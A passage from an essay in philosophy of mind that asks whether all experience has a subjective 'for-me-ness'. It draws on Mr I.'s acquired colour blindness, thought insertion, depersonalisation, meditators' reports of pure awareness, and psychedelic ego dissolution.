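Someone who has never seen colours need not find grey skin repellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who could not see colours, as a real-life counterpart of Jackson's Mary. Nordby had been colour-blind since birth, so colourless food looked normal to him. Mr I.'s horror therefore probably depended on his having been used to colours, even though he could no longer picture them.

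His later life supports this. By the second year he preferred twilight and night, when he saw better, and boasted that he could read number plates from four blocks away. Zeki suggested green sunglasses, which sharpened the edges of things in bright light. He came to feel that he saw textures and patterns that colour hides from other people, and his black-and-white paintings were a success. He stopped grieving for colour, although his colour vision had not returned.

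So Mr I.'s world was ruined at first and good later, although his loss of colour stayed the same. That counts against any view on which the worth and meaning of things depend on particular colours. A phenomenologist could answer that the greys had changed as well, since a dead grey and the grey of a fine texture do not look the same. Mr I. said that "grey" did not describe what he saw, and that ordinary language had no word for it. The tests could not show whether his greys felt the same in the second year as in the first week, because sorting yarns from light to dark measures only their order.

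### Thoughts that seem to belong to someone else

Some people with schizophrenia report thought insertion. Guillot quotes a patient who looks out at a pleasant garden and finds that "the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews [a well-known broadcaster] come into my mind". Another patient says that her own thoughts might have the same content as the alien ones but feel different. If so, a thought's content can stay the same while its apparent owner changes.

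The philosopher Thomas Metzinger concluded in 2003 that these thoughts are conscious but that patients have no sense of owning or producing them. He took this to show that experience does not require mineness.

Zahavi and Kriegel, who hold that every conscious state has for-me-ness, reply that a thought can be someone's because she produced it or because it occurs in her stream of consciousness, where she is aware of it as nobody else is. On their view, patients who report inserted thoughts deny only that they produced them. A woman who complains that someone has put a thought into her mind does so because she, not the person she blames, has to experience it. They add that her experience may differ from other people's by including a feeling of alienation, rather than by lacking something.

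A patient known as DP saw things normally but did not immediately recognize that he was the one seeing them, and had to work this out. Timothy Lane argues that until DP did so, the experience was nobody's as far as he could tell. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that the experience was still available to DP in a way it was not available to anyone else, and that this is all they mean by for-me-ness.

Guillot suggests that patients with inserted thoughts lose mineness, the awareness that an experience is their own, but keep for-me-ness and some awareness of themselves. Patients with depersonalisation may lose self-awareness too. One was so detached from a pain that it felt "as if it were somebody else's pain", but she could still tell that it was a pain and report it directly. On Guillot's account, Metzinger is right that mineness can disappear, and Zahavi and Kriegel are right that for-me-ness need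 not disappear with it.

However, Zahavi and Kriegel treat a patient's ability to report an experience directly as a sign that it was given to her. Any experience she can report in this way therefore counts as having for-me-ness, whatever she says about it, so no patient could describe an exception from the inside. The cases give little support to the claim that *all* experience has for-me-ness, since they could not have counted against it.

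### Awareness with nothing in it

Meditators sometimes describe the opposite of an alien thought, a state of awareness without thoughts, perceptions or feelings. Zahavi and Kriegel's view rules out such a state, since they say that for-me-ness always comes with some other content. Valberg's view, on which the horizon is nothing apart from what is present within it, seems to rule it out too.

Alex Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators online in five languages for *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire*. They received 3,627 responses, 1,403 of them usable. Participants rated an experience of "pure awareness" on 92 items, and a statistical analysis sorted the answers into 12 groups, including peace and silence, wakeful presence, and awareness without an ego. Metzinger's *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) discusses more than 500 written descriptions.

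The survey shows that many meditators recognize something they are willing to call pure awareness, but not that the state has no content. Peace is a feeling, and other groups of answers concern bodily sensation, space, thoughts and emotions. The participants had also chosen to join a study of pure awareness, and many had practised in traditions such as Zen that teach people what to look for. They described the experience from memory, sometimes long afterwards.

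Metzinger has proposed that the simplest kind of experience is the brain's representation of its own wakefulness, or readiness to respond. He denies that it involves a self, and does not think it is for-me-ness on its own. If his proposal is right, pure awareness has a content, and a representationalist can explain how it feels. The state would then be an exception to Zahavi and Kriegel's view only if it were also given to nobody. Meditators who say that no self was present may mean only that they were not thinking about themselves.

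Psychedelic drugs can produce a loss of self more quickly. In *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics*, Matthew Nour and colleagues (2016) tested a short questionnaire on 691 people online and found that ego dissolution was more closely tied to psychedelics than to cocaine or alcohol. One item is about dissolution of the self, but another is about feeling at one with the universe. Someone can feel at one with the universe without losing her perspective, since it still appears to her, even if only as something she is no longer separate from.

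*Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière et al., 2018) therefore distinguishes several ways of losing self-consciousness. A meditator may stop telling herself stories about her life and still feel where her body is. Another person may lose the sense of having a body or a location while thoughts continue. Millière and colleagues think that in a few cases, especially after strong doses of fast-acting drugs, all forms of self-consciousness may disappear at once. If they are right, me-ness and mineness are not essential to experience, but for-me-ness in Guillot's minimal sense is harder to rule out.

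Recordings of brain activity do not yet help much. In *Complex slow waves in the human brain under 5-MeO-DMT* (2025), George Blackburne and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 29 people before and after they inhaled 12 milligrams of 5-MeO-DMT, a drug known for abolishing the sense of time, space and self. Slow waves grew stronger and lost their usual organization. This confirms that the drug drastically changes brain activity, but nobody knows which pattern of activity would mean that an experience had no subject.

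Reports of selfless states also face an objection that Metzinger himself raised in 2003. If a person remembers the state as something she went through, she must apparently have been present in it. Millière and Albert Newen reply in *Selfless Memories* that a memory can represent the person remembering even if the original experience did not. The buyer may remember being so absorbed in the smell of the tomatoes that she had no thought of herself, and think of that moment as hers only when she remembers it. This answers the objection, but it also means that remembering an experience as one's own is not evidence that the experience involved a self.

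The reports would be more trustworthy if meditators made them sooner. A meditator could press a button as soon as a state without content ended and describe the state then, so she would have to remember it for seconds instead of years. She could not press the button during the state, because deciding to press it and feeling it under her finger would both be content.
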